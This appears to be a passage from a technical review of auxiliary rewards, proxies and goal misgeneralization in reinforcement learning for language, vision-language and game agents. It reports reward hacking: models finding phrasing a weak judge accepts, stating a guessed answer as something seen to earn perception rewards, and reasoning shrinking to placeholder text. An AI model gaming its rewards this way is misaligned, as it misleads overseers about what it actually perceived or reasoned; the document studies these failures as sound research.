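| Both added | 53.0% |
| Both added, 20% of the judge's verdicts flipped | 51.5% |

The two terms together added 2.4 points, almost half of which came from the repetition penalty alone. The last row is no better than the repetition penalty without any perception reward, so an error rate of 20% seems to eliminate the judge's benefit. Xiao and colleagues present that row as a sign of robustness because it is still above plain GRPO.

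Changes in the descriptions are more direct evidence that perception improved. On the same 50 problems, 10 descriptions went from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong, compared with 4 and 2 after training on answers alone.

The weight on the perception reward mattered little, as any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave an average between 52.5% and 53.0%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalization. The image-masking loss was far more sensitive to its weight, perhaps partly because it can exceed 1, while the perception reward cannot.

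The quality of the judge mattered much more. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two mathematics benchmarks (46.1% against 47.4%, and 24.2% against 25.1%). The perception reward rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, which suggests the model had found wording the weak judge would accept. The same thing happened when the researchers dropped the notes and had a larger vision-language model compare the response with the image, a version that averaged 51.0%.

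Even a perfect judge would leave some loopholes. The reward counts statements from the notes, so an invented detail that contradicts none of them does not lower it. The model can also produce some of the notes without looking at the image. In a sample of 99, Xiao and colleagues classed 82% as visual, while the model could get another 10% by reasoning and 8% from the text of the question. In a second geometry dataset only 25% were visual, so they did not train on it.

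### The blindfolded reasoner

Writing notes for every image is laborious. *Visionary-R1* (2025) had avoided it by having the model write a caption first, and rewarding the caption if a language model could answer the question from it without the image. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, developed this into a method called Perception Verification. The model alternates between blocks of perception, which should only report what is in the image, and blocks of reasoning. A text-only model with 14 billion parameters, the "blindfolded reasoner", receives the question and the perception blocks. The reward is

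reward = answer reward + 0.3 × perception reward

where the perception reward is 1 if the blindfolded reasoner gets the answer right and 0 otherwise. A length limit discourages the model from describing everything in sight.

The method also uses the verdict to estimate which tokens caused a wrong answer. If the perception blocks were sufficient, the error probably lies in the reasoning, so the method raises the advantage of the perception tokens by 20% of its absolute value. If the blocks were insufficient, it lowers the advantage by the same amount. An advantage of −0.5 thus becomes −0.4 or −0.6 for the perception tokens and stays at −0.5 for the rest.

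V*, InfoVQA and HRBench, in the table below, test fine visual detail, while MathVista depends more on reasoning.

| Training | V* | InfoVQA | HRBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for separate blocks, no training | 68.3% | 78.1% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Answer reward | 79.7% | 82.3% | 70.1% | 74.4% |
| Perception reward added | 83.1% | 84.3% | 72.5% | 74.1% |
| Blame assigned by block as well | 86.6% | 87.0% | 74.2% | 73.8% |

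The perception reward and the assignment of blame each contributed about half of the 6.9-point gain over the answer reward on V*, but the MathVista score barely changed.

Asking for descriptions without rewarding them did not help. The untrained model scored 71.4% on V* with an ordinary prompt, 3.1 points higher than with the prompt that asked for separate blocks. *VTPerception-R1* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that telling a 7-billion-parameter model to describe the image before answering lowered its score on three of four benchmarks. Giving the model accurate descriptions raised its score on all four.

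Wang, Xu and colleagues checked the blindfolded reasoner by having three people judge 979 sets of perception blocks. The reasoner's results matched the majority judgment in 86.3% of cases. In 9.2% it failed on a description that people found sufficient, and in 4.5% it succeeded on one that they found insufficient.

This check misses the easiest way to earn the reward, which is to put the answer in the perception block. In one of the paper's sample outputs, the question is which of four company logos is absent from a set of slides, and the perception block states that Amazon's AWS is missing and is therefore the correct answer. The blindfolded reasoner only has to copy it. The human judges would also have passed this block, because they had to decide whether the text was enough to deduce the answer, not whether it described the image. A model could guess the answer, report it as something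 it saw, and earn both rewards.

*Seeing with You* (2026) calls putting the answer in the caption "answer shortcutting" and treats it as a key failure of such rewards. It uses another language model to check each caption for the answer and sets the reward to zero if the answer appears. A harder case is a caption that invents evidence for a guessed answer without stating the answer. A judge that never sees the image cannot detect this, but a reward based on notes like those in *Perception-R1* would at least give no credit for the invented evidence.

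### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is an input to its answer, and developers who monitor this reasoning hope that the answer depends on it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether rewarding correct answers makes the answer depend on the reasoning.

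Causal importance compares the model's answer with and without parts of its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave:

causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities, each treated as a yes-or-no distribution. If the answer's probability is 0.9 before any reasoning and stays at 0.9 throughout, the measure is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, the measure is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

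Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning is enough without the question. A stronger model reads the reasoning, with the final answer deleted, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the model didn't need the reasoning there. In an extreme case, a Llama model's reasoning on one type of logic puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt. But both measures rose on a set of difficult mathematics problems, and accuracy on them improved from 11% to 56%.

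Adding either measure to the reward with a weight of 1 raised both measures, while final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. The models wrote more intermediate steps and calculations. Three more runs with the causal-importance reward, at a weight of 0.8, also reached similar final accuracy, although these models learned more slowly at first. The researchers did not repeat the runs with the sufficiency reward because of the cost.

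A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, since the stronger model would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured sufficiency after deleting paraphrases of the question, and it still improved. They have no comparable check for causal importance, which would also be high if a model wrote filler and settled on an answer only in the last few words. The increase in concrete steps suggests that this was not the main effect. But steps that influence the answer may still be wrong, and neither measure tests for this.

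### An early attempt in the maze

Before these studies, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) had a language model judge how an agent pursues its goal in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They used a maze game from Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese is always in or near the upper right corner, and the mouse learns to go to the corner.

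They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and showed GPT-4 some of the agent's paths. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 choose the better of two paths in 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on its choices. Finally, they resumed training in the original mazes with

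reward = λ × reward model + (1 − λ) × reward for reaching the cheese

GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself.

The researchers repeated this with ten sizes of the region in which the cheese could appear during training. With λ = 1, where only the reward model counted, the agent found cheese in new places more often than an ordinary agent for seven of the ten sizes. The gain was largest at size 4. In the larger regions, the ordinary agent already learned to look for the cheese. With λ = 0.5, the method made no difference for regions smaller than 4. Nait El Barj and Sautory explain that the reward model's penalties for heading to the corner were rare and mild, so the reward for reaching the cheese outweighed them.

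### Where a judge has something to judge

The later rewards worked better partly because they gave feedback far more often. Yang and colleagues' experiment penalized every needless search by half the reward for a correct answer. The perception reward in *Perception-R1* gives partial credit for each statement, so two correct answers can receive different rewards. Perception Verification gives only one verdict per answer, and its gain roughly doubled when that verdict changed the updates to the perception blocks specifically.

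They also judged the choice the designers cared about rather than a distant consequence of it. The searches, descriptions and reasoning all appear in the model's output, where a judge can examine them, whereas a mouse's path through a maze doesn't show what the mouse was looking for.

The improvement also came with little loss of main reward. Skipping a useless search or describing a figure correctly does not make the answer worse, so the model could satisfy both terms at once. These experiments do not test a reward for giving up a shortcut that increases the main reward.

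Even frequent feedback from a good judge is not enough if the wrong choice never shows up in training. When the cheese was always in exactly the same place, the language model's feedback did not help, even with λ = 1. Every path to the corner was also a path to the cheese, so even a flawless judge would have had nothing to penalize. The same is true of the original CoinRun levels.

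## Training cases that separate the cues

Designers can also leave the reward alone and change the training levels. If the coin is far from the right-hand end in some levels, a policy that only runs right misses it in those levels and earns less.

### Coins in other places

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin appeared in a random place. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

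Shah and colleagues spread the coins over only the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agents collected coins anywhere in it. Their original agent, trained with the coin always at the end, earned nearly the same reward in test levels whether the coin was visible or invisible, so it was finding coins by accident.

Agents needed more varied training in mazes than in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues enlarged the corner region in which the cheese could appear, agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The layout may explain the difference. An agent that runs to the right through a CoinRun level passes near most coins, so a habit of grabbing coins near the end can also work earlier in the level, but a mouse heading for the corner of a maze may never come near the cheese.

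Longer training episodes are sometimes enough to separate the cues. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns reward for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Monsters were almost always present in 25-step training episodes, and agents trained on these episodes kept collecting shields in longer tests, even after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this.

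The share of separating levels an agent needs depends on the task, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games followed the proxy until the share reached about 10%, but in the third game 1% was enough to prevent this.

### Searching for the separating levels

Designers who do not know the proxy cannot place such levels deliberately. Minimax-regret training uses a second algorithm, the adversary, to look for them. It relies on regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one:

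regret(π, level) = best possible return in the level − return of π

The adversary picks the mix of levels Λ on which the current policy has the most regret, and training looks for the policy with the smallest maximum:

min over π of [ max over Λ of regret(π, Λ) ]

Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner, and the cheese is worth 1. The mouse's regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and close to 1 when it is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of levels, the average regret is about 0.01, and ordinary training may stop there. The adversary can train the mouse on those levels alone, which raises the average regret to nearly 1. An adversary that looked only for low reward might choose mazes where the mouse cannot reach the cheese. Regret is 0 in those mazes because no policy could do better.

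Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy can see the whole level and its maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return after deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of levels it meets. This holds because some policy acts optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. The bound is looser when the policy sees only part of the level.

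The theorem assumes that the adversary can train the policy on the separating levels and that the reward is correct there. It also assumes that training gets close to the minimax solution, which current methods do not always do.

In practice, the adversary stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the policy on them. PLR⊥ can store only levels found by random sampling, while ACCEL also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the game where the proxy was the corner, both methods produced the intended behaviour with 1% separating levels, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL produced the intended behaviour in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels.

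That calculation is rarely possible outside simple games. The practical substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The levels that separated the cues in that game had few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance, and the estimate understated its regret.

The adversary also needs a way to reach the separating levels. If random sampling never produces one, PLR⊥ has none to store. ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only if its edits can turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

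### Two candidate rewards and one bit

An agent can also look for cases that separate the cues without receiving any reward in them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the end, then had it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

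A person could then look at an example image for each candidate and choose the coin, which gives the agent one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two candidates, with no human choice. The table gives results on 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
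|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues think the ordinary agent's small lead over always moving right may come from avoiding monsters and obstacles. Some of ACE's lead might have a similar cause, since ACE practised in the new levels. But in one recorded level, ACE went back for a coin while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The paper does not report how well an agent trained on the true reward would do in these levels, so it is unclear how close 71.7% is to the achievable maximum. The algorithm is proprietary, and the test covers only one game.

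Shah and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a system keeps several functions that fit the training data and defers to people when the functions disagree. They warn that the system may defer too often if it acts only when all the functions agree.

### Learning without looking

The same ambiguity arises in vision-language models when they can earn reward without using the image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, measured how much of the usual improvement from reinforcement learning depends on training images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on geometry problems for 100 steps, varied only what accompanied each question, and tested every model with the real images. The untrained model scored 17.5%.

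| Shown with the training questions | Gain in accuracy | Share of the real-image gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 points | 100% |
| Written caption | 17.1 points | 72% |
| Nothing | 13.7 points | 57% |
| Grey canvas | 12.5 points | 52% |

For the 7B model, training on grey canvases recovered 78% of the gain, though with only one run per condition. Learning the answer format does not explain the result, because the grey-canvas models still recovered 51% of the gain on the 497 of 601 questions where the untrained 3B model already gave a readable answer.

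None of the 3B models gained more than 5 points without the image at test time, so all of them needed it. Removing the image from a test can therefore show that a model uses images, but not that it learned to use them from the training images.

To find out which skills had improved, Ye and colleagues used plots of labelled points. In one task, an arrow marks a point and the model must give its coordinate. In another, which they call grounding, the model is given only the point's name and has to find it first. Each question comes with two plots that have different answers, and the model must get both right, so a model that ignores the image scores zero. Training on real images raised the 3B model's score by 14.3 points on the arrow task but only 1.8 on grounding. Training on grey canvases raised its arrow-task score by 13.8 points and lowered its grounding score by 2.8.

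Longer training made grounding worse. These are two runs of 400 steps, with real images throughout:

| Training step | Geometry, run 1 | Grounding, run 1 | Geometry, run 2 | Grounding, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 45.0% | 49.6% | 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 40.7% | 45.3% | 41.3% |

The model's geometry accuracy more than doubled, but the model also changed in ways that the score did not show. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, 137 of the 601 geometry answers switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of three correct answers. The length of training may not be the only cause of the loss, because these runs also trained the vision encoder and used a different reward and an unfiltered set of questions.

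The three 100-step grey-canvas runs made mostly the same errors. In a separate comparison of these runs, 59 of the grounding pairs that the untrained model had solved were lost in at least one run, and 39 in all three. All three runs got the same 40 individual plots wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. Many of the wrong answers were the correct coordinate plus one, or the correct coordinate with its sign flipped. Most also appeared in at least one run trained on real images, so grey canvases are not the cause.

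The larger model did not show this loss. After 100 steps on real images, the 7B model's grounding score had risen by 3.5 points. On grey canvases it rose by 1.2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

### Scenes that require looking

Ye and colleagues then built training questions that a model can rarely answer without finding something in the image. One asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In the first plot of a pair, that point is K8, at (−1, −1). In the second, K8 is at (6, −1), so the answer to the same question changes from −1 to 6. In other pairs, a different point becomes the target, or the change doesn't affect the answer. Half of the training prompts ask only which point is the target.

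The questions must also be of suitable difficulty, because GRPO learns nothing about correctness from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. If each answer is right with probability p, a group of five contains both kinds with probability

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

This is 94% when p is 0.5 but only 10% when p is 0.02. Before training, the researchers therefore sampled 16 answers to each question with the image and 16 without it. Without the image, the model was right in only 133 of 46,080 attempts. For 92.9% of the questions, the image raised the success rate and the model was sometimes but not always right.

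They trained the 7B model on 2,880 of these prompts, with plots of 8 or 12 points. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format, with no extra reward for looking at the image. On new plots with 20 points, accuracy at finding and reading the target rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100. When they replaced the test images with grey canvases, accuracy fell to zero.

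Two controls used the same questions and reward. One replaced the training images with grey canvases. The other kept the real images but added a caption that a larger model had written without seeing the question. The table gives the average change after 30 steps in tests with the image alone.

| Training input | Change in target finding |
|---|---|
| Real image | +32.3 points |
| Real image and caption | +12.0 points |
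| Grey canvas | −3.3 points |

The grey-canvas model almost never earned the reward for a correct answer, so it had little to learn from. The caption comparison is more informative, because the model had the same images with and without captions and answered about as many training questions correctly (97 to 99% with captions). Yet it gained nearly two thirds less with captions, presumably because it could often read the answer from the text.

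The reward was also a poor guide to when to stop training. It passed 0.97 by step 13, but target finding on new plots with 12 and 20 points kept improving until step 75.

The skill transferred to the separate grounding task, where the score rose from 76.8% to 94.8% although the model had never trained on questions that name the point. But scores for reading tables and marked plots in other visual formats changed by at most 5.3 points. All training scenes were artificial plots, so the method's value for natural images is unknown.

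Training only on such scenes also has a drawback. The researchers did one 30-step training run for each mixture of these scenes and ordinary visual questions. Before training, the model answered 50.9% of the ordinary questions correctly.

| Share of constructed scenes | Change in target finding | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
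| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

A one-third share produced most of the gain in target finding and kept ordinary accuracy at or above its starting level, but it lost most of the improvement from ordinary training.

The 3B model also learned from the constructed scenes. On 20-point plots, it went from 24.5% to 54.5% in 30 steps, while the 7B model went from 47.0% to 80.0%. The gains were similar, but the 7B model had already reached 67.5% after 10 steps.

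### Cues that predict nothing

Designers can also make a known proxy useless by assigning it at random. Li and colleagues did this for the control models in their photograph-rating study. Besides the source sentences and the letters A and B, they tested a suggested rating of either 4.50 or 1.50, and a neutral sentence repeated either eight times or once.

The table shows how much the average rating of the same image, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed when its text switched from the version paired with bad images in the matched training to the version paired with good images.

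| Added text | Untrained model | Trained with shuffled text | Trained with text matching quality on about 90% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source described as good or bad | 0.235 | 0.006 | 1.360 |
| Suggested rating | 0.820 | 0.007 | 1.372 |
| Letter A or B | −0.013 | −0.004 | 0.108 |
| Repeated sentence | −0.034 | −0.009 | 0.587 |

The untrained model followed the suggested rating, and training with shuffled ratings nearly eliminated this tendency. The reward was the same in both kinds of training. However, each model was tested on the same kind of text it was trained on, so the results do not show whether it would ignore a new kind.

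*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to hints such as a claim that 90% of people choose a certain answer. The hint was right half of the time. The paper also added a term to the reward. When the hint was wrong, this term was +γ₁ for a correct answer and −γ₁ for following the hint. When the hint was right, it was −γ₂ for a wrong answer and zero for a correct one.

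They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, then tested it on two-option questions from other subjects:

| Prompt | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Correct hint | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Wrong hint | 70.1% | 83.3% |

With a wrong hint, the trained model also did better than untrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which scored 72.5% and 75.2%. Correct hints still helped it about as much as before, whereas consistency training had reduced the effect of both correct and wrong hints. But the model did not show this selectivity on new questions from the training subjects. It scored 80.8% on them without a hint, 78.3% with a correct hint and 68.7% with a wrong one, so wrong hints still lowered its score considerably.

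Training only on wrong hints made the model less likely to follow any hint, even a correct one. The share of answers that stayed the same when a wrong hint appeared rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, but the share that stayed the same when a correct hint appeared fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

Balanced hints were not enough by themselves in this study, where Wang and colleagues found that rewarding only accuracy gave results indistinguishable from those of the untrained model. In the photograph study, though, shuffling had worked without an added term. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues' version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the bonus and penalty produce larger updates on questions with wrong hints.

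The added term also means that the hint is not neutral with respect to the total reward. On two-option questions, leaving aside a small reward for format, the average rewards of two simple policies are

always follow the hint: (1 − γ₁) / 2

always oppose the hint: (1 + γ₁ − γ₂) / 2

Opposing the hint earns more reward whenever 2γ₁ is larger than γ₂. A model that knows the answer still does best by giving it, but one that is guessing could gain by opposing the hint. The table shows high accuracy when hints are correct, which suggests that this was not a serious problem in practice.

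The model's resistance to the hint used in training carried over unevenly to other influences. Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 85.0% with distracting information that favoured the wrong answer, but only from 73.1% to 75.6% with false claims of expert support. When the correct answer was the second option, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%, so the model still preferred the first option.

### Knowing what to vary

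Designers must already suspect that the policy might rely on a cue before they know to vary it, as when they shuffle a hint or move a coin. The constructed plots required less specific knowledge, because Ye and colleagues had to decide that the answer should depend on finding a point in the image but did not have to identify every shortcut in ordinary questions.

Constructed cases can also introduce new proxies. To check for these, the researchers trained simple classifiers to distinguish twin plots using features such as file size and image statistics. In two of the three groups of plots used to track learning, a classifier slightly exceeded the limit they had set. They therefore based their main result on a separate set of 20-point plots that passed this check and four others.

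Minimax regret and ACE can find a proxy that nobody has named, but both need access to situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior. Shah and colleagues note that it is hard to anticipate all the relevant variety, because many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. In their hypothetical example, a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic learns to book restaurants rather than whatever meeting places its user prefers. A search over simulated schedules would reveal the difference only if the simulator gave the user some reason to avoid restaurants.

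## When the auxiliary signal and the reward compete

Yang and colleagues' penalty for needless searches did not have to outweigh the reward for correct answers. An auxiliary signal is less likely to keep a policy on the intended cue when following the proxy earns reward that following the intended cue does not, for instance because the policy finds the intended cue harder to read on some questions.

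### How large the weight has to be

Compare two finished policies, one that relies on the intended cue and one that relies on the proxy. Let R be a policy's average task reward and S its average score on the auxiliary signal. The total objective favours the intended policy if

R_int + λ S_int > R_proxy + λ S_proxy

If the signal scores both policies equally, λ drops out and no weight helps. A prediction head in the original CoinRun levels is in this position. If the rewards are equal and the signal prefers the intended policy, any λ above zero breaks the tie. If the proxy policy earns more reward, the signal opposes the reward, and λ has to exceed

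λ* = (R_proxy − R_int) / (S_int − S_proxy)

Suppose the proxy policy earns a reward of 0.95 and scores 0.2 on the auxiliary signal, while the intended policy earns 0.90 and scores 0.7. The threshold weight λ* is then 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and a designer might choose 0.2 to leave a margin. If the tasks change so that the intended policy earns only 0.80, the threshold rises to 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3, and a weight of 0.2 is too small to favor the intended policy.

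| Policy | Task reward | Signal score | Total at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Intended, at first | 0.90 | 0.7 | 1.04 |
| Intended, later | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.94 |

The signal still prefers the intended policy by as much as before, so checking the signal would not reveal the problem.

Setting λ very high from the start causes its own problem, because some policies score well on the signal at the expense of the task. A policy that scores 1.0 on the signal but only 0.10 on the task gets a higher combined reward than the original intended policy once λ passes 0.80 / 0.3, or about 2.7. The image-masking term in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization* failed in roughly this way when its weight was too high.

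Averages can also hide a partial failure. Suppose the average loss of 0.05 comes from two equally common kinds of question. Using the intended cue instead of the proxy loses no reward on the first kind and 0.10 on the second, and the auxiliary signal is 0.5 higher for the intended cue on both. A weight of λ = 0.15 is above the average threshold of 0.1 but below the second kind's threshold of 0.2. The best policy then uses the intended cue on the first kind and the proxy on the second. It totals 1.018, compared with 1.005 for always using the intended cue and 0.980 for always using the proxy. A conflict test containing only the first kind would show complete protection.

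### Why potential-based shaping cannot choose the cue

Reinforcement learning has an older kind of added reward, called shaping, which guides an agent towards a distant goal. An agent in CoinRun might get a little reward for each step that brings it closer to the coin. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and pays the agent for the change in that number:

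F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step, s′ the state after it, and γ the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode, all the terms in between cancel:

Σ γᵗ [γ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

This requires Φ to be zero in the state that ends the episode. Every policy that starts in s₀ then collects the same total from shaping.

If γ = 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the coin, an agent that starts ten steps away and walks straight to the coin collects a shaping reward of 10. An agent that first takes two steps back loses 2 and then gains 12, which also totals 10. An agent that jumps over the coin and ends the episode 20 steps beyond it gains 10, loses 20, and gets 20 back when the potential returns to zero at the end, again for a total of 10.

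Shaping therefore gives both policies the same signal score, so λ drops out. Shaping cannot break a tie between two optimal policies or reverse a difference in reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the ordering of policies stays the same even if the potential function is wrong. Shaping can still change which of two tied policies an agent finds, because it changes the feedback during training, but the objective scores them equally.

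Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. A signal that can change which cue a policy relies on can therefore also harm its performance on the task. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action scores best, and a bonus at every step can favour an agent that puts off finishing.

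*TACO* scores tool calls using the potential-based form, with the correctness of a trial answer as the potential. Its appendix does not claim that the guarantee holds in practice, partly because GRPO normalizes the scores afterwards.

### What GRPO does to λ

As with the penalty for needless searches, GRPO's normalization can cancel the weight that a designer sets. If four answers are all correct and one also gets a bonus of 0.01, the rewards are 1.01, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.0025 and the standard deviation about 0.0043, so the answer with the bonus has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. A bonus of 1 gives exactly the same advantages. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which turns 1.73 into 1.5 but changes nothing else in the argument.)

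Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the general result. If every answer in a group earns the same task reward and answer i has auxiliary score b_i, its advantage is

A_i = (b_i − b̄) / (s_b + ε/λ)

where b̄ and s_b are the mean and standard deviation of the auxiliary scores, and ε is a tiny constant, here 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. The weight survives only in ε/λ. For a bonus of 1 to one answer in four, cutting λ from 1 to 0.0001 lowers the advantage only from 1.73 to 1.69.

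Gwak and Ritter deliberately kept their bonus small. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without an answer key, rewarding answers that agreed with the majority. Among those answers, the bonus or penalty was at most 0.05, while the gap between agreeing and disagreeing was about 2, so the bonus could never make a disagreeing answer score higher than an agreeing one. But when all the answers agreed, even if they were all wrong, the bonus alone determined the direction of the update, and the update was still of ordinary size.

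Two such bonuses, one for confidence and one for a particular pattern of uncertainty over the course of a solution, each raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by about 2 points. A language model also graded correct solutions without being told how they had been picked. It rated the confident solutions higher than randomly picked ones, but rated those with the favoured pattern slightly lower than random. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a signal rewards what its designers intended.

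In groups with both correct and incorrect answers, the task reward supplies most of the variation, so the bonus has little effect on the advantages. With task rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and a bonus of 0.1 for the first and third answers, the advantages are +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, close to the +1, +1, −1 and −1 they would be without the bonus. The advantages of the two correct answers differ by only 0.2. If all four answers had been correct, the same bonus for two of them would have made their advantages 2 higher than those of the other two.

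The effect is starker when the signal opposes the reward. Suppose a group contains two correct answers that follow the proxy and two wrong answers that follow the intended cue and get the bonus λ. Their rewards are 1, 1, λ and λ. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 for every λ below 1, the same as without a bonus, and they reverse for every λ above 1. A weight of 0.01 therefore acts at full strength when following the intended cue loses no reward, but has no effect in this group.

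The balance also shifts as a model improves. More of its groups become unanimous, so the auxiliary signal gains influence on questions the model has mastered, even if λ stays fixed.

### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop GRPO from treating different combinations of rewards alike. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two answers in a group. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −1 and +1 whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although an answer that satisfies both rewards should get a stronger update. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for continuous rewards. If the other answers in the group are fixed, GRPO gives two versions of an answer the same advantage when their total rewards match, even if their individual rewards differ.

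GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

A_i = w₁ A_i(reward 1) + w₂ A_i(reward 2)

It then rescales the sums over the whole training batch. In the example, totals of 0 and 2 now give −2 and +2 before the rescaling, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −1 and +1.

This also restores the weight's intended effect. Suppose the signal has a weight of 0.1, and four answers have task rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with the signal present for the first and third. Their advantages are +1.1, +0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. If all four answers are correct, the signal contributes +0.1 or −0.1, instead of GRPO's +1 or −1. The signal therefore separates answers with the same task reward by 0.2 in both groups, and rescaling over the batch keeps the two gaps equal.

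Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, cannot resolve a direct conflict between two rewards, as one of Liu and colleagues' own examples shows. Three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so their totals are equal and the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. The two normalized rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel under GDPO too, although Liu and colleagues present the example as a difference that GDPO preserves. The outcome still depends on which reward has the larger weight.

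Over five runs training Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of its answers were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers.

A test on mathematics is closer to the case of competing terms. Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and also responses of at most 4,000 tokens, although hard problems often need more. These are the results on AIME, a difficult competition:

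| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: GDPO | Too long: untrained | Too long: GRPO | Too long: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beats GRPO on both measures, but every trained model is less accurate on AIME than it was before training. Models learn to give short responses more easily than correct ones. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped.

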